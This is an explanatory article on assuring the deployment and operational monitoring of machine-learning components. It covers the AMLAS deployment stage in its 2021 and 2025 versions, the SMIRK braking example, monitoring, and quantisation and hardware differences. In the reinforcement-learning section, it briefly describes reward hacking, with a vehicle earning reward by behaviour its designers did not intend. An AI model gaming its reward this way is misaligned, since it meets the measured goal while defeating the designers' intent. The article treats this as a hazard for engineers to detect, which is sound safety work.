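# Assuring the deployment and operational monitoring of machine-learning components

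## What is being assured when a machine-learning model is deployed?

Deployment assurance is the part of safety engineering concerned with putting a trained machine-learning model into a larger system, such as a car, an aircraft or a hospital's diagnostic service. Before the model goes into use, engineers have to show that the system will be acceptably safe with it, and they have to keep that demonstration valid for as long as the system runs. This is a different problem from building an accurate model, because a model can pass every test its developers set and still make a car more dangerous once it runs on the car's computer and controls the brakes.

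Suppose a manufacturer wants to put a camera-based detector of stop signs and pedestrians in a car. Its developers trained it by supervised learning, in which a program adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs match the correct answers attached to a large set of examples. They trained it offline, so the function was fixed before installation. The detector met its targets on images kept back from training. This case combines the stop signs from a worked example in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) with the pedestrians from SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built in a driving simulator and described in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*.

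### Model, component and system

The ML model is only the trained function, which takes an image and returns a list of labelled boxes. The ML component is the model together with the software and hardware that run it. The system is the whole car, including the radar, the brakes, the software that decides when to use them and, usually, a human driver.

In SMIRK, the model's error rates were a poor guide to those of the component that contained it. On the verification images within 80 metres, the model alone had a false-positive rate of 0.21% per image, above the limit of 0.1%. The developers had placed a second network after the model to reject images unlike the training data, which brought the component's rate down to 0.015%. This also raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, still within the 7% that the requirement allowed.

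Safety can be judged only for the whole system. Suppose the detector misses a stop sign. If the miss lasts three frames of video and the car is doing 20 mph, the detector picks up the sign in the fourth frame and the car brakes as usual. If the miss lasts for the whole approach, a map that records the sign or an attentive driver may still stop the car. Without either, at 50 mph and with someone on the crossing, the same miss can kill. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, estimated in *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) that a pedestrian struck at 20 mph has a 1% chance of dying, compared with 19% at 35 mph and more than 80% at 50 mph. The analysis, which Monfort and Mueller (2025) later published as *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, used data from 202 crashes, so the exact percentages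 are somewhat uncertain.

A model's errors also differ in how much they matter. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 matters less than misreading it as 70. Borg and colleagues judged that a driver can often compensate for a missed pedestrian by braking, but cannot counteract a car that brakes hard for nothing. Many of SMIRK's remaining false positives were children nearly 80 metres away. Braking for them would have been right, but the model had boxed them too loosely for the detections to count as correct.

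### From a hazard to a number

A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm. In this example, the hazard is that the car fails to stop at a stop sign because it has not detected the sign. A system safety requirement is a condition that the whole car must meet so that the risk from this hazard is acceptable. Paterson and colleagues suggest using a careful and competent human driver as the standard and setting a limit on missed signs per 1,000 miles. If the limit were one and the car passed 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles, it could miss at most one sign in 200.

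The detector, however, processes frames, and the car gets many frames of each sign. From the frame rate and the rule by which the car's software combines detections, engineers can work out how many frames per sign the detector has to get right. They also need to work out the distance within which it must do so, which depends on the car's top speed and its braking on a bad road. Paterson and colleagues conclude that the detector must correctly detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. They also limit false detections to under 1% per frame, because a car that stops for no reason risks a rear-end collision. Position errors are limited to 1.2 metres, because a sign meant for traffic leaving a motorway must not stop a car that is staying on it.

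These are still requirements about signs and metres. An ML safety requirement is the part given to the model, in a form that testers can measure on data. They compare each box that the model draws with the ground truth, the correct answer, which here is a box that a person drew around the sign. The usual measure is intersection over union:

IoU = (area that the two boxes share) / (area that they cover together)

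A perfect match scores 1. Paterson and colleagues then require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This summary score combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. A second requirement applies the same threshold across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, and sign obstruction or damage.

This last translation invites the most doubt. Hawkins and colleagues warn that over-reliance on a single measure tends to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria and still behave in unintended ways. A detector can average 95% over a test set if it misses each sign in an occasional frame, which is harmless, but also if it never detects one sign in twenty, which is not. Borg and colleagues addressed this by also requiring that, in 99% of five-frame sequences, the component miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame. Paterson and colleagues ask developers to show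 that a model above the threshold satisfies all three original requirements, and they count the choice of precise metrics among the method's open questions.

The 80 metres also depends on things outside the detector. The British motoring organisation RAC gives learner drivers a rule of thumb by which a car needs 240 feet (73 metres) to stop from 60 mph and 315 feet (about 96 metres) from 70 mph. A computer may react faster than a driver, which would shorten these distances, but a wet road lengthens them. So the same detector may be good enough for one car and inadequate for a faster one. The car's top speed is a deployment assumption, meaning something about the platform, the surrounding system or the environment that developers take as true and that the safety argument depends on.

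### The safety case and AMLAS

Engineers set out that argument, with supporting evidence, in a safety case, which argues that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. (*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) defines the wider term "assurance case" to include other properties, such as security.) The central claim for the detector would be that it satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the environment described. The context that limits this claim includes the car's design, the component's role and the operating domain (often called the operational design domain), which is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. SMIRK's operating domain was deliberately narrow, covering only single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. Its safety case does not support using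 it outside those conditions.

The argument also depends on assumptions. One that AMLAS includes in every such argument is that the engineers responsible for the whole system identified the right requirements, which the people assuring the model cannot establish on their own. The evidence consists of items such as test results, design records and reviews of the data. Even for SMIRK's case of one pedestrian on an empty road, AMLAS required 34 separate items, counting the arguments themselves. If an assumption turns out to be false, the test results remain true but no longer support the claim.

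AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method for building this kind of safety case; Richard Hawkins and five colleagues at the University of York published it in February 2021. It has six stages:

1. In safety assurance scoping, engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements fall to the ML component.
2. In safety requirements assurance, they turn these into measurable requirements on the model and check that the original intent has survived.
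3. In data management, they specify and gather separate data sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. In model learning, developers train candidate models and select one that meets the requirements on the internal test data.
5. In model verification, people independent of the developers test that model on data it has never met, prove properties of it mathematically, or both.
6. In model deployment, engineers install the model and show that the system safety requirements hold in the real system and will go on holding in operation.

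In practice, engineers need much more from the first five stages than the trained model, the only product of those stages that Hawkins and colleagues list among the inputs to Stage 6. The system safety requirements and the descriptions of the car and its environment are also inputs, but they existed before Stage 1 began. The requirements from Stage 2 are the standard for judging the component in use, and the data from Stage 3 are the best record of the kinds of input the model has received. Engineers use the errors found in Stages 4 and 5 to predict which errors the rest of the system will have to tolerate. SMIRK's log of such errors includes cases with partly hidden pedestrians and distant children.

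The method mainly addresses offline supervised learning. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at York lists applications to satellite-based wildfire alerts and sepsis treatment, as well as SMIRK, on its page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The sepsis system used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for good outcomes, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) has since adapted the method to this kind of learning.

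### Four gaps that verification leaves

If the detector passes Stage 5 with no problems found, the results cover only one model, run on the testers' machine with the testers' images.

The car's computer may not run quite the same model. In Paterson and colleagues' example, developers build the detector with one software library, but the small computer in the car needs a lightweight version that stores the model's internal numbers at lower precision, which may reduce accuracy. Timing can also change. SMIRK's slowest response in system testing took 51.6 milliseconds, well within the 100 milliseconds allowed by its requirement of ten frames per second, but that requirement applied to the simulation. Developers would need to measure response times again on a slower processor in a real car.

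Interaction with other components is the second gap. Borg and colleagues ran SMIRK through 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. In every one, the system recognised the pedestrian in the first possible frame after the radar estimated that a collision was less than four seconds away, and it braked at once. It still hit the pedestrian in two of them. One pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking barely reduced the speed before impact. The other started 15 metres ahead, and the car had slowed from 11 metres per second to about 3 when it struck. A more accurate model could hardly have helped, since recognition was already immediate. The system had also met its top requirement, which was to begin braking when a collision was imminent, not to avoid the collision. Tests of the model on still images cannot reveal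 such problems. Simulation can, and so can a shadow deployment, in which the new component runs on live inputs while another system still makes the decisions.

A deployed model may also meet inputs outside the tested range. In IIHS's standard night-time test, the dummy pedestrians wear black shirts and blue trousers, and the 2023 Honda CR-V earned an "advanced" rating. Kidd and Spivey (2025) tried other clothes in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, much as road workers do, neither the CR-V nor a Mazda CX-5 slowed at all under any of the street lighting tested. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one trial across the whole study. The tests covered complete braking systems rather than the models inside them, and IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*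 (2025) does not establish the cause. The problem is not limited to these two cars, though. The AASHTO Journal reported that when the motoring club AAA tested four vehicles at night, the effects of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those developers used to build the model. A runtime monitor, which checks inputs, outputs, internal states or surroundings while the system operates, can give some protection. A monitor is of little use without a fallback, which is what the system does when it cannot rely on the ML component. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car has a pedestrian detector developed for daylight, so it measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

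Finally, conditions change after testing ends. Distribution shift is a change, over time or between places, in the kinds of inputs a model receives or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. These predictions are highly sensitive to which patients a hospital admits, and that varies with how many beds are free, so an unchanged model can become wrong within weeks. Change is likely to be slower for the stop-sign detector (a new design of sign, a scratched lens), but a safety case written at installation will still go out of date. Through-life assurance means keeping the safety case valid from first use until retirement.

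AMLAS has also been criticized over this fourth gap. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) objects that the method concentrates on development and, although it supports monitoring after deployment, does not fully address components that keep learning in operation. The objection about continued learning does not apply to a detector whose training ended before installation, but the one about the focus on development does. Paterson and colleagues largely concede the latter, naming as an open question how to build monitoring that keeps the requirements and verification evidence valid throughout the component's life.

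## What does the deployment stage of AMLAS require?

Six researchers published Stage 6 of AMLAS in the 2021 guidance (Hawkins and colleagues) and revised it in 2025 (Paterson and colleagues). In both versions, engineers go through the stage for the first installation and again for every later update of the component. The versions differ considerably in the documents engineers have to produce and in the questions they have to settle by some other method.

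### Installing the model and predicting its errors

The deployment stage in the 2021 version of AMLAS has three activities, numbered 15 to 17 because the numbering continues across all six stages. In Activity 15, engineers install the model on its intended hardware, connect its inputs to the sensors and pass its outputs to the rest of the system. They may do this in steps, first on the computer alone, then in a subsystem, then in the whole car. They also check whether the developers' assumptions about the hardware were correct. If the network runs too slowly on the car's computer, the developers may have to train a smaller one.

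Much of this activity deals with errors, because even a well-verified model gives some wrong outputs. Hawkins and colleagues require the system to stay acceptably safe when this happens. To design such a system, engineers have to predict the errors and record their predictions in the *erroneous behaviour log*. They start from the failures found in Stages 4 and 5 and can add to the log after testing the integrated system. The log also covers bad inputs to the model, which may come from sensor noise, other components, a complicated scene or an attacker.

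An error rate alone would make a poor entry. In one of the guidance's examples, a pedestrian detector has to be right 80% of the time, and the car decides whether a pedestrian is there by the majority of a series of frames. Suppose the series has five frames and the errors are independent of one another. The chance that at least three frames are right is then

10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.94

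But consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so a detector that misses a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van will probably miss them in all five frames, and the vote will not correct the error. Engineers can choose a sensible response only if the log records when errors occur and how long they last, which is presumably why Hawkins and colleagues ask for the "nature and characteristics" of the errors.

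While the system runs, it must monitor the model's outputs and internal states and add any errors it finds to the same log that lists the errors predicted before installation. Hawkins and colleagues do not explain how a newly observed error should reach the people who designed the responses to the predicted ones, beyond a general "feedback and iterate" loop that connects all six stages.

Activity 15 also requires engineers to identify and record key assumptions, such as good lighting, check during operation that they still hold, and provide some protection in case they do not. The 2021 version has no separate document for this.

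### Testing the system in scenarios

In Activity 16, engineers test the integrated system against a set of *operational scenarios*. Each is an imagined sequence of events involving interactions between the system, its users and its surroundings, and among the system's own components. For a self-driving car, the guidance suggests changing lanes on a motorway, going round a roundabout and stopping at a red light. For a system that diagnoses retinal disease, a scenario can follow a patient's route through the clinic.

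The engineers compare the outcomes with the system safety requirements and record them as the integration testing results. These tests evaluate the whole system, as did the simulations that revealed SMIRK's two collisions.

The value of a passed test depends on its scenarios, so engineers have to show that these represent situations the system may really meet. If they test in a simulator, they also have to show that it resembles the real environment closely enough. Hawkins and colleagues warn that simulators often simulate sensor noise badly, for example the stray reflections that confuse lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

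Activity 17 is to construct the argument. The guidance's description is mostly left over from Stage 5, and gives the verification argument pattern as the input and the verification argument as the output. Anyone who follows this text literally will build the wrong argument, although the lists of inputs and outputs at the start of the stage make the intention clear.

### The 2021 argument

AMLAS presents its arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way of drawing a safety case as a diagram. Each claim, or goal, has a label beginning with G, and lines connect it to the smaller claims that support it. The items of evidence at the bottom of the diagram are called solutions. A claim may also have a context, which specifies what the claim is about, or a justification, which explains why some choice was good enough, but neither is evidence that the claim is true.

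The top claim, G6.1, is that the deployed component still meets the safety requirements allocated to it. Two claims support G6.1. G6.2 is that the component meets the requirements once integrated, and G6.3 is that it continues to meet them in operation.

Claim G6.2 depends on the tests. G6.4 is the claim that the system met the requirements in the chosen scenarios, and the integration testing results are the evidence for it. G6.5 is the claim that any simulation used was close enough to the real system.

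G6.3 needs a longer argument. It rests partly on G6.6, the claim that the system is designed so that none of the errors in the log leads to a breach of the safety requirements. G6.6 in turn depends on G6.8, that monitoring will catch any such error that could cause a breach, and G6.9, that the system's response will be acceptable. The system might respond by switching to a backup or to a reduced but safe mode of operation. Suppose the log lists a predicted error in which low sun prevents the stop-sign detector from working for several seconds. For G6.8, engineers would need evidence that the car can detect the failure, perhaps because its map shows a sign where the detector reports none. For G6.9, they would need evidence that braking based on the map alone is safe enough, including for the car behind.

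The other claim supporting G6.3 is G6.7, that the behaviour observed in operation continues to satisfy the requirements. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that a complete safety case needs argument and evidence for this claim, but they provide no pattern for it and refer engineers to their programme's online *Body of Knowledge*. This evidence is not available at installation, so until the system has been in use for some time, the argument that it is safe in operation rests on its design.

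That design argument covers only the errors in the log. If engineers did not predict an error, they will not have designed a response to it, and a monitor will catch it only by chance. AMLAS therefore requires a justification, J6.2, that engineers identified the erroneous behaviours sufficiently well. For a car on public roads, J6.2 is probably the hardest item in the diagram to provide.

Monitors can need assurance too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a learned monitor that must pass independent verification before it runs alongside the component it monitors. Engineers who use such a monitor to support G6.8 add a second model with its own errors.

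### What changed in 2025

Paterson and colleagues replaced the three activities with four. Engineers first record their assumptions in a *deployment assumptions log*, which covers the hardware that will run the model, the kind of sensors that will supply its inputs, and the supporting software libraries. The log also covers the likely distribution of inputs and the strategies for detecting use of the component outside its safe scope. For the stop-sign detector, the log might contain the car's top speed, the camera's model and mounting height, the frame rate, and the countries whose signs appear in the training data.

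Engineers next validate the deployment platform by comparing its actual hardware and software with those in the log. They can still deploy the component if there is a difference, but they have to show that the difference does no harm. For instance, if the car uses a newer version of a library, they need enough verification evidence that the new version is compatible with the old one. They record the outcome in a validation report.

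Integration testing comes third and now has a written plan that sets out the tests, the expected results and why the tests should be sufficient. Its purpose is narrower than in 2021: to check that the platform has not made the model's performance worse. In the worked example, engineers rerun the verification activities on the car's own hardware because a lightweight software library has changed the model slightly. Paterson and colleagues place system-level testing outside AMLAS, and integration tests planned this way would not have exposed SMIRK's two collisions.

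The last activity is again to build the argument, which now has six claims. G6.1 is still that the deployed component satisfies the allocated requirements, and three claims support it:

- G6.2 is that no difference between the assumed and the actual hardware or software compromises the requirements. The evidence is the validation report.
- G6.3 is that integration testing shows the deployment to be sufficient. It depends on G6.5, that the tests are good enough to confirm the assumptions about the target system, and G6.6, that the component passed them. The evidence consists of the test plan and the results.
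- G6.4 is that a through-life assurance process will ensure acceptable management of any violated assumption during operation.

The diagram shows no evidence for G6.4, only the assumptions log as context. In the text, Paterson and colleagues write that engineers can use the log as evidence that the monitoring requirements are complete and correct. Even if they are right, a list of things to monitor cannot show that anyone is monitoring them or that the response will work. G6.4 therefore has the least support of the claims, although it covers the longest period, from installation to retirement. Evidence for it would have to include things such as tested monitors, a named team with the authority to withdraw the component, and records of how that team handled earlier violations.

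### Online and offline monitoring

Paterson and colleagues describe monitoring more fully in the text than in the diagram, and distinguish two kinds. *Online monitoring* takes place while the system runs and compares the component's performance with the safety requirements from Stage 2. If the component falls short, the wider system has to recover, for example by switching to another component or another mode. As an example, they cite Denney and Pai, who derived measures to monitor and matching recovery actions for uncrewed aircraft that taxi using a neural network.

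In *offline monitoring*, people look for wider changes in the environment or the organisation that may have made the requirements unsuitable. Paterson and colleagues mention a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer. During deployment, its assurance team found hazardous conditions that nobody had identified at the design stage. In one of these, the system correctly classified a sample as cancerous but marked too little of the tissue on its map. This would have counted as a success if the team had measured only correct classifications. Because of this discovery, the team returned to the hazard analysis on which Stage 1 depends.

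Online monitoring is difficult to do as described. The stop-sign detector's main requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which engineers can't calculate on the road because nobody has drawn the correct boxes around the signs ahead. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about image classifiers in aircraft, whose performance in flight is hard to assess without ground truth. In practice, engineers have to monitor a proxy that they hope will change when performance does.

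### Gains and losses

| | 2021 guidance | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Integrate the model; test the integration; build the argument | Capture assumptions; validate the platform; test the integration; build the argument |
| Main log | Predicted and observed errors | Deployment assumptions |
| Integration tests | Whole system in operational scenarios | Model's performance on its real platform |
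| Claims about operation | The design copes with predicted errors (G6.6, G6.8, G6.9); observed behaviour stays safe (G6.7) | A through-life process manages violated assumptions (G6.4) |
| Claim without evidence | G6.7 | G6.4 |

The assumptions log is an improvement because there is now one list to check before each change. Under the 2021 guidance, an engineer could record the daylight assumption in any document, and a colleague who planned to sell the car in northern Norway might never find it. Platform validation was also easy to overlook in the 2021 guidance, where it took up a paragraph of Activity 15 and had no report or claim of its own.

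The 2025 version of the stage no longer includes the error log, the operational scenarios or the claims about detecting and responding to errors. Paterson and colleagues still write that the wider system must be able to recover, but their diagram has no box for this. The new G6.4 does not replace the missing claims, because it concerns violated assumptions, and a model can be wrong while every assumption holds. For example, a stop-sign detector that meets its requirement can still miss the sign in up to 5% of frames, even in good weather, with the right camera and in the right country. The 2021 argument covers those misses under G6.6, but no claim in the 2025 version does.

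The revision can be defended by arguing that these claims belong in the safety case for the whole car. Paterson and colleagues refer engineers to SACE, a companion method from York for autonomous systems in complex environments. Habli and colleagues, who combine the two methods, put redundancy and monitoring in the argument about the system and use AMLAS for the argument about the model. This division may be better for a manufacturer that uses both methods. It is risky for a team that uses only AMLAS, because the team can complete every box in the 2025 diagram without considering what the car does when the detector is wrong. Until a system-level safety case is in place, it is prudent to adopt the 2025 activities and keep the 2021 error log.

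### Which version York distributes

The University of York still appears to distribute the 2021 version, and the revised stage seems to exist only in the journal article. In November 2025, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Download AMLAS* page offered a single PDF with no version number, and the copy on one author's York web page is labelled "Version 1, February 2021". In August 2026, the Centre's main AMLAS page did not mention a revision, and the software tool it offered dated from May 2022. York researchers who adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning in July 2025 also worked from the 2021 documents.

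The 2021 and 2025 versions of AMLAS use the same labels for different things. [DD] refers to the error log in 2021 and the assumptions log in 2025. Activity 16 is integration testing in one version and platform validation in the other, and G6.3 has changed from a claim about operation to a claim about testing. A safety case that cites any of these labels therefore needs to state the version.

### The view from healthcare

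The most detailed outside comment on the stage comes from medicine, in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022). Laher and colleagues went through the 2021 guidance with two manufacturers, in three one-hour workshops each. Manufacturer A planned to install its system, which acts as the second reader of mammograms, at many hospitals' screening sites. Manufacturer B's system picks out patients at high risk of needing unplanned care, and the manufacturer's own staff then coach those patients.

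Laher and colleagues found that AMLAS places most of the responsibility for safe deployment on the developer. This suited manufacturer B, which runs its own system. Manufacturer A, however, needs the hospitals, because they own the computers, the imaging equipment and the clinical routine that the system has to fit into. English health standards already divide this work, with one safety standard for the maker of a health IT system and another for the organisation that deploys it. AMLAS allows the hospital to take part but does not explicitly require it.

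Manufacturer A's practice also shows how often a company may have to repeat the stage. At each new site, the company tests its current model on local data and calibrates it with that site's data if it doesn't perform well enough. It then freezes and monitors the deployed model, and a multidisciplinary team must approve any change that affects the safety requirements. Since engineers must go through Stage 6 for every update, a company with fifty hospitals could end up with fifty slightly different deployment arguments. The manufacturers understandably prefer automatic logs to ones that staff complete by hand.

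Laher and colleagues' main criticism was that Stage 6 does not cover routine monitoring and modification in enough detail, and they wanted additional stages for both. Their sample of two companies was small, as they acknowledge, and the reviewers were not entirely independent, since one of them, Ibrahim Habli, co-wrote AMLAS. But this criticism hardly depends on the sample, because anyone can confirm it by looking for the evidence under G6.7.

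The English health service responded with NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023. It tells manufacturers to divide responsibilities clearly with the adopting organisation. NHS Digital wants clear evidence from any manufacturer that claims it can integrate and monitor the system without the adopter's input. It also recommends that clinicians help write the operational scenarios and judge the integration tests.

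NHS Digital put monitoring and modification under existing claims from the 2021 version instead of adding stages for them. Monitoring fits under G6.3, the claim about safe operation, but modification went under G6.8, which is about detecting errors and has little to do with who may change a model. Manufacturers must also set a safety requirement for distribution shift, which NHS Digital calls data drift, but a summary table and the main text give different places in the argument for showing that they have met it. The guidance answers the complaint about shared responsibility much better than the one about detail. It requires both parties to be vigilant and keep fail-safes ready, but does not specify how often to check performance or how large a decline should stop the system.

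Paterson and colleagues' account of online and offline monitoring can be read as a second reply. They still treat monitoring as part of Stage 6, and they list continuous assurance throughout a system's life as future work. The York group is developing a separate framework for this, called transfer assurance.

### Reinforcement learning

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for offline supervised learning. They thought that parts of it might also be useful for other kinds of machine learning, particularly those about safety requirements and data, but they did not mention deployment as one of these parts.

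*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* adapts all six stages as AMLAS-RL. Its example is a simulated wheeled vehicle that must deliver goods without hitting an obstacle or spending too long in unsafe zones. Stage 6 keeps the error log, operational scenarios and integration testing results from the 2021 AMLAS, but the content of the log changes. A detector's error is usually a wrong answer about one image, but a single movement of the vehicle is often neither right nor wrong. Spending one time step in an unsafe zone breaks no requirement, but spending more than 20 does, so engineers have to record sequences of states and analyse them over a longer period.

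Longer records also help engineers find *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward through behaviour that its designers did not want. The vehicle might learn to make every journey in reverse. It would reach its destination and satisfy all the navigation requirements, but it might damage the goods, depending on how it carries them. The AMLAS-RL scenarios therefore cover the whole delivery, including the tasks before and after the drive. If the log shows that a particular movement leads to crashes, developers can add a *post-shield*, which replaces the model's chosen action with a predefined safe one.

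The account of Stage 6 is an untested plan, because the example vehicle did not pass Stage 5. The vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions. It did so in 60.8% of 500 general trials but in only 57.6% of 250 trials that began close to the obstacle, and it spent an average of 23.48 time steps in unsafe zones.

### Large language models

Paterson and colleagues say in a footnote that their paper mainly concerns traditional models, such as neural networks that classify images, rather than generative ones such as large language models. This limit matters in practice because, as Habli and colleagues point out, developers are already working to put language models and vision-language models into self-driving vehicles.

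*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a classical safety case does not transfer to generative models, and each undermines a different part of Stage 6. Developers discover many of a generative model's capabilities only after training, some unexpected behaviours appear only in tests that resemble deployment, and the model's behaviour varies with the wording of the prompt. An error log can list the ways a detector misses a stop sign because their number is limited. It is hard to see how anyone could justify claiming that a similar list for a language model was sufficiently complete.

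There is also often no stable ground truth, so evaluators compare the model with the people or software that did the job before, or use a substitute such as agreement among experts. Engineers could still write an integration test plan, but a pass would often mean only that the model is no worse than the existing system. That is a weaker standard than a requirement derived from a hazard, especially if nobody ever showed that the existing system was safe.

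The third reason is that an outside company often supplies the model and may change it without notice. Both versions of Stage 6 require engineers to repeat the stage for every update, which they cannot do if they do not know about the update. The 2025 assumptions log would help a little, since engineers could record the assumption that the supplier has not changed the model, but someone would still have to find a way to check it. An organisation that runs a fixed copy of a model on its own computers avoids this problem, but not the other two.

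Habli and colleagues respond with two kinds of argument. They keep AMLAS for models with a specific purpose. For general-purpose models, whose suppliers rarely specify an intended context, they propose a separate argument about capabilities, in which developers show either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. They also allow for cases in between. For example, they suggest that the purpose-specific argument could justify the use of *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. A hospital assistant that answers staff questions from the hospital's treatment guidelines might qualify. Its engineers could describe the users, the setting and the document collection in an assumptions log, much as they would for a detector, but they would still have to decide what counts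 as a wrong answer and how the hospital would notice one.

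## Does the model behave the same on the deployed hardware and software?

A deployed model usually behaves almost the same as the verified one, but the differences can matter for safety. Between the last verification test and the first drive, several programs rewrite the stop-sign detector, and its images start coming from a new camera and new processing software. Platform validation determines what has changed and whether the change breaks a safety requirement.

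### From the training machine to the car

Developers usually train a network on a server, in a framework such as TensorFlow or PyTorch. A converter then translates it into the format of the runtime, the program that runs the network on the device. An optimiser simplifies the network, for example by merging two consecutive operations. For each remaining operation, a compiler or the runtime selects a kernel, a small program written for a particular kind of chip. Engineers often also quantise the network, storing its numbers at lower precision.

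Each step can go wrong without an error message. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 reported issues with converters for ONNX, a common exchange format. In a third of the reported failures, the converted model computed something different from the original. These were bug reports, so the figure does not measure how often conversion fails.

*DiTOX* (Louloudakis and Rajan, 2025) ran the standard ONNX optimiser on 130 published models. The optimiser does not lower numerical precision, so the outputs should have stayed the same. The ranking of the labels changed in 28 of the 93 classifiers, though the top label never did. Two versions of the object detector YOLOv3 still found almost all the same objects, but their boxes had an average IoU of only 0.85 with the original ones. That could matter for the stop-sign detector, which has to place signs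 to within 1.2 metres. Another 12 models crashed the optimiser or came out invalid, but these failures are easy to notice.

The images also change before they reach the network, because other software resizes them and rescales their pixel values. If the developers trained on values from 0 to 1 and the car supplies values from 0 to 255, the network will still draw boxes, but probably useless ones. Differences in preprocessing can also distort a comparison of the model before and after export. *MobileAgeNet* (2026), which estimates age from photographs of faces, had a slightly different error after export than during training, but the training pipeline had randomly altered its validation images and the exported one had not. To test the conversion alone, the developers compared two exported versions on the same images.

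Differences between sensors are harder to find, because recorded test images all come from the old sensor. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a cancer-screening model whose X-ray images may come from several types of machine, or from one type with different settings. They require engineers to define which types and settings are allowed. If the car's manufacturer changes the camera, somebody has to collect images with the new one and label them.

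### Quantising one weight

During training, a computer typically stores each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. Suppose the weights in one layer lie between −0.508 and 0.508, and engineers want to store them as 8-bit integers from −127 to 127. Each step then represents 0.508 / 127 = 0.004. For a weight of 0.1234, the calculation is

0.1234 / 0.004 = 30.85, which rounds to 31

31 × 0.004 = 0.124

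The device stores 31 and works with 0.124, an error of about half a percent, in a quarter of the space.

Now suppose that one other weight in the layer is 5.08. If all the weights share a scale, each step represents 0.04. The first weight becomes 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, and a weight of 0.015 becomes zero. The large weight has made all the others less precise, a problem engineers can reduce by giving each channel of the layer its own scale.

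*BarkNet-Lite* (2026) is a network that identifies 20 tree species from photographs of their bark. Its accuracy stayed at 95.91% after conversion to TensorFlow Lite at full precision, but fell to 84.27% with 8-bit quantisation. Quantising only the weights lowered accuracy nearly as much. The developers suspect this happened because the weights in different channels have very different ranges, but they did not test this explanation or try the usual remedies.

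The values that pass between layers also need scales. Engineers choose these by running sample images through the network, a step called calibration. For the person detector in *Moving Like a Human* (2026), careful calibration gave an average precision of 0.694, against 0.702 before quantisation. The software library's default calibration gave 0.361 with the same weights. An entry in the assumptions log that records only "8-bit quantisation" would therefore leave out the calibration method, the detail that affected precision most.

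### The TensorFlow Lite example

The lightweight library in Paterson and colleagues' example is TensorFlow Lite, now called LiteRT according to *EdgeMark* (2025). Its compiler quantises the weights of a detector built in TensorFlow. The car's computer is the one in the assumptions log, so only the software differs. Engineers who repeat the verification on that computer must show that the degraded model still satisfies all three requirements, on missed signs, false detections and position errors.

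Rerunning the tests would reveal a large loss of accuracy, like that of the tree classifier, but it leaves two gaps. First, verification in the example also includes mathematical proofs that fog up to a certain density will not change the model's answer on the verification images. These proofs apply to the original weights, so engineers would have to repeat them for the quantised weights. Second, the model has to reach a mean average precision of only 0.90. If quantisation lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.91, the detector still passes, but it may fail on different images than the original did. Any list of known errors from Stages 4 and 5 may therefore be wrong for the model in the car.

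### The same model on different chips

The same model file can give different predictions on different processors. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one quantised image classifier on several processors with the same 1,000 images. When two processors used the same integer kernel, their predictions matched on all 1,000 images, but when the kernels differed, they matched on only 958 to 965. Processors add up integer products exactly, but kernels differ in how they rescale and round the result. The full-precision version gave identical predictions on every pair of processors tested.

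Overall accuracy hardly changed, because new errors and new correct answers cancelled out. But some cars carry two different computers so that each can check the other, and in this case their outputs would differ on about 4% of images even when nothing was broken. An engineer who treated every difference as a fault would get constant false alarms.

Shin also found a much worse failure, in which one Qualcomm accelerator discarded the scales supplied with a quantised model and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. The model compiled and ran without any error. Another manufacturer's compiler rejected the same kind of file, which is safer. Shin tested only one unit of each device, so the results may not hold for every chip of the same type.

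Running a model at full precision does not guarantee the same behavior either. In *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) substituted published kernels designed to run faster on graphics processors into 13 models. Every kernel had passed the usual test, which checks that its outputs are close enough to those of a reference kernel. In 2,739 trials, 55% of the substitutions changed at least one of the model's final answers, although accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in 95% of them.

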